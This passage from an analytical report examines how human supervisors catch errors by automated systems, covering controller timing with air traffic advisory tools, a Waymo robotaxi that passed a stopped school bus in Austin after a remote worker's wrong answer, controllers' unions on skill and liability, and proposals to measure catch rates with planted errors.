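A controller who notices an error can correct it only if enough time remains. Let $T$ be the time until the aircraft lose separation. The time left for the aircraft to manoeuvre is

$$T - (t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{speak}} + t_{\text{crew}}).$$

In the earlier example, aircraft B is climbing from 24,000 feet across the path of aircraft A at 30,000 feet. A tool recommends a direct climb to 36,000 feet, assuming that B will climb at 2,000 feet per minute, and the controller agrees. But B climbs at only 1,500 feet per minute. After 3 minutes and 32 seconds, the two aircraft will be 5 nautical miles apart horizontally and only about 700 feet apart vertically, so they will lose separation.

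The delays in this table are assumptions for illustration.

| Step | Time taken | Time since the climb began | B's altitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller notices the slow climb | 90 seconds | 1:30 | 26,250 feet |
| She checks the conflict and chooses a remedy | 30 seconds | 2:00 | 27,000 feet |
| She gives the instruction and hears it repeated | 15 seconds | 2:15 | 27,375 feet |
| The crew begins to level off | 15 seconds | 2:30 | 27,750 feet |

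That leaves 62 seconds before the loss of separation. B can still level off below 29,000 feet, so the controller has caught the mistake in time. But if another problem occupies her for one more minute, B will have reached 29,250 feet when the crew begins to level off. B will then be less than 1,000 feet below A, and two seconds later the aircraft will be within 5 miles of each other.

In this example, the controller takes 90 of the 150 seconds to notice the problem, so an earlier warning would help much more than a faster radio call. Software that compared B's climb with the forecast could raise an alert as soon as the aircraft was 300 feet too low, which would happen after 36 seconds and save 54 seconds. If the software also suggested a remedy, the controller would have to check that too.

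Drivers have far less time. A car at 100 kilometres per hour covers 140 metres in five seconds, so a remote worker who needs five seconds to understand a scene cannot prevent a collision with a mattress 100 metres ahead. A person in the car avoids the communication delay but may still fail to prevent a crash. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, a test car under automated control with a safety driver on board killed a pedestrian, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*.

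### A remote worker's wrong answer

Robotaxi companies use remote workers mainly to advise cars that are unsure what to do. On 12 January 2026, one of these workers gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin, Texas, according to the preliminary facts in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m., the bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it. Three other vehicles then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car's software sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went by before a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind it did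 the same. There was no crash.

The software had stopped correctly and asked for help when uncertain, much as Koopman recommends, but the worker's answer led it to commit a violation. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account does not explain why the worker answered "No". The video might have been unclear, the worker might have looked too briefly, or the passing traffic might have suggested that the signals were off.

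This incident also helps explain how Waymo's cars could keep passing school buses after the November 2025 software fix. A fix that made every car stop would not have prevented this violation, because the car did stop. One incident cannot show how many of the later violations had the same cause.

Seven companies told Senator Edward Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. Senator Markey's office (2026) replied that the Austin case casts doubt on this claim. A car can reject some bad advice, such as an instruction to drive into an obstacle that its sensors detect. But if it could reliably recognise a wrong answer about a bus's signals, it would not have needed to send the question. It would be safer to keep the car stopped unless its software detects that the signals are off and the worker also reports that they are off, although the car would sometimes wait needlessly.

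Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty for 3,000 cars that drive more than 4 million miles a week. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 workers could answer 8,400 an hour, or nearly three per car. That may be plenty on a normal day, but if a power cut led 1,000 cars to request help at once, the last would wait about seven minutes.

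None of the seven companies disclosed how often remote staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how much their errors matter. If Waymo's cars sent one request per 100 miles, they would send 40,000 a week, and an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean 40 wrong answers a week. At one request per 10,000 miles, the same error rate would mean one wrong answer every two or three weeks.

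### Skill, blame and the controllers' organisations

The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) holds that AI should support controllers' decisions and never replace them. It also wants controllers to be able to manage their airspace safely whenever a tool fails. IFATCA's *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025) warns that controllers may lose skills they no longer practise, and calls for refresher training at least once a year.

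Training becomes more important if managers use a tool to put more traffic through each sector. Suppose a controller can handle 12 aircraft by hand and 18 with the tool. Twelve aircraft form 66 pairs that could come into conflict, and 18 form 153. If the tool fails, she has more than twice as many pairs to check as she can handle by hand, perhaps with less recent practice. If employers have not kept controllers trained, IFATCA wants traffic reduced to match the controllers' remaining skill. But reducing traffic takes time, because aircraft already in the sector may need more than ten minutes to leave. Managers who want the extra capacity would have to train controllers to handle the first minutes of a failure at the higher load.

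IFATCA also warns that legal liability could weaken supervision. If a controller rejects optional advice she thinks is wrong, and two aircraft then lose separation, IFATCA expects that she would probably be liable. A controller who fears this may follow advice she doubts. Her employer could reduce the pressure by stating in advance that it will not punish a reasonable rejection, though a court might still hold her liable.

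IFATCA complains that controllers often join a project only when the tool reaches the simulator, after others have decided what it should do. WWNO reported that NATCA, the American controllers' union, said it could not judge SMART's effect on the workforce because it had no part in developing the tool. Representative Rick Larsen told the December hearing that aviation unions were contradicting the FAA's assurance that SMART leaves controllers' procedures unchanged.

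These organisations have an interest in protecting controllers' jobs, and IFATCA lists possible job losses among its concerns. That is a reason to test their claims about skill and liability, but not to dismiss them.

### When advice helps despite its errors

Tired and overloaded controllers make mistakes too. The FAA is short thousands of certified controllers, according to WWNO, and many of those it has work mandatory overtime. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy says SMART will reduce their stress by preventing congestion before it reaches them. Dave Riley, a retired controller, expects SMART to be a useful extra tool but doubts it will do much about the staff shortage.

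A tool that advises controllers directly could improve safety even if they sometimes accepted bad advice. Let $e_0$ be the share of conflicts that a controller mishandles without advice, $e_g$ the share with good advice and $e_b$ the share with bad advice. If a share $q$ of the advice is bad, the tool improves safety when

$$(1-q)\,e_g + q\,e_b < e_0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q < \frac{e_0 - e_g}{e_b - e_g}.$$

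The table assumes that a controller with good advice mishandles one conflict in 10,000.

| Mishandled without advice | Mishandled after bad advice | The tool improves safety if bad advice is rarer than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1.8% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 30% | 1.0% |

In the last row, an overloaded controller makes three times as many mistakes without help, so she can benefit from a less accurate tool. This supports giving advisory tools to understaffed centres. But the benefit shrinks if managers respond to the lighter workload by giving each controller more aircraft. The calculation also treats every mishandled conflict as equally serious, although bad advice could produce worse conflicts than ordinary human mistakes.

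### Measuring how often supervisors catch errors

Researchers could measure how controllers respond to bad advice by planting errors in otherwise ordinary simulator shifts. They would recruit qualified controllers who had used a tool for months. A few of the tool's recommendations would contain the kinds of mistake it is known to make, such as relying on a climb that the aircraft cannot achieve. The researchers would count how many of these errors the controllers corrected in time and compare the results with the same traffic handled without the tool. They would also count the good recommendations that controllers rejected, because someone who rejects everything catches every error but gets no benefit from the tool.

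The planted errors have to be rare, or the controllers will start looking for them. Like a run-time monitor, controllers would have to catch about 300 errors in a row to show that they miss no more than 1 percent. If the tool made 30 recommendations an hour and one in 100 contained an error, the test would take about 1,000 simulator hours. With an error in every tenth recommendation, it would take only 100 hours but would probably overstate how many errors controllers catch. Researchers could split the experiment between the two rates to see how quickly performance falls as errors become rarer.

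Robotaxi companies could do this more cheaply during normal work by occasionally sending remote staff a recorded scene with a known answer, when no real car was waiting for the reply. If each of Waymo's 70 workers on duty received one such scene per eight-hour shift, the company would collect 300 answers in less than two days. The scenes could include school buses with their signals on and off, and the company could publish the error rate for each and the number of real requests.
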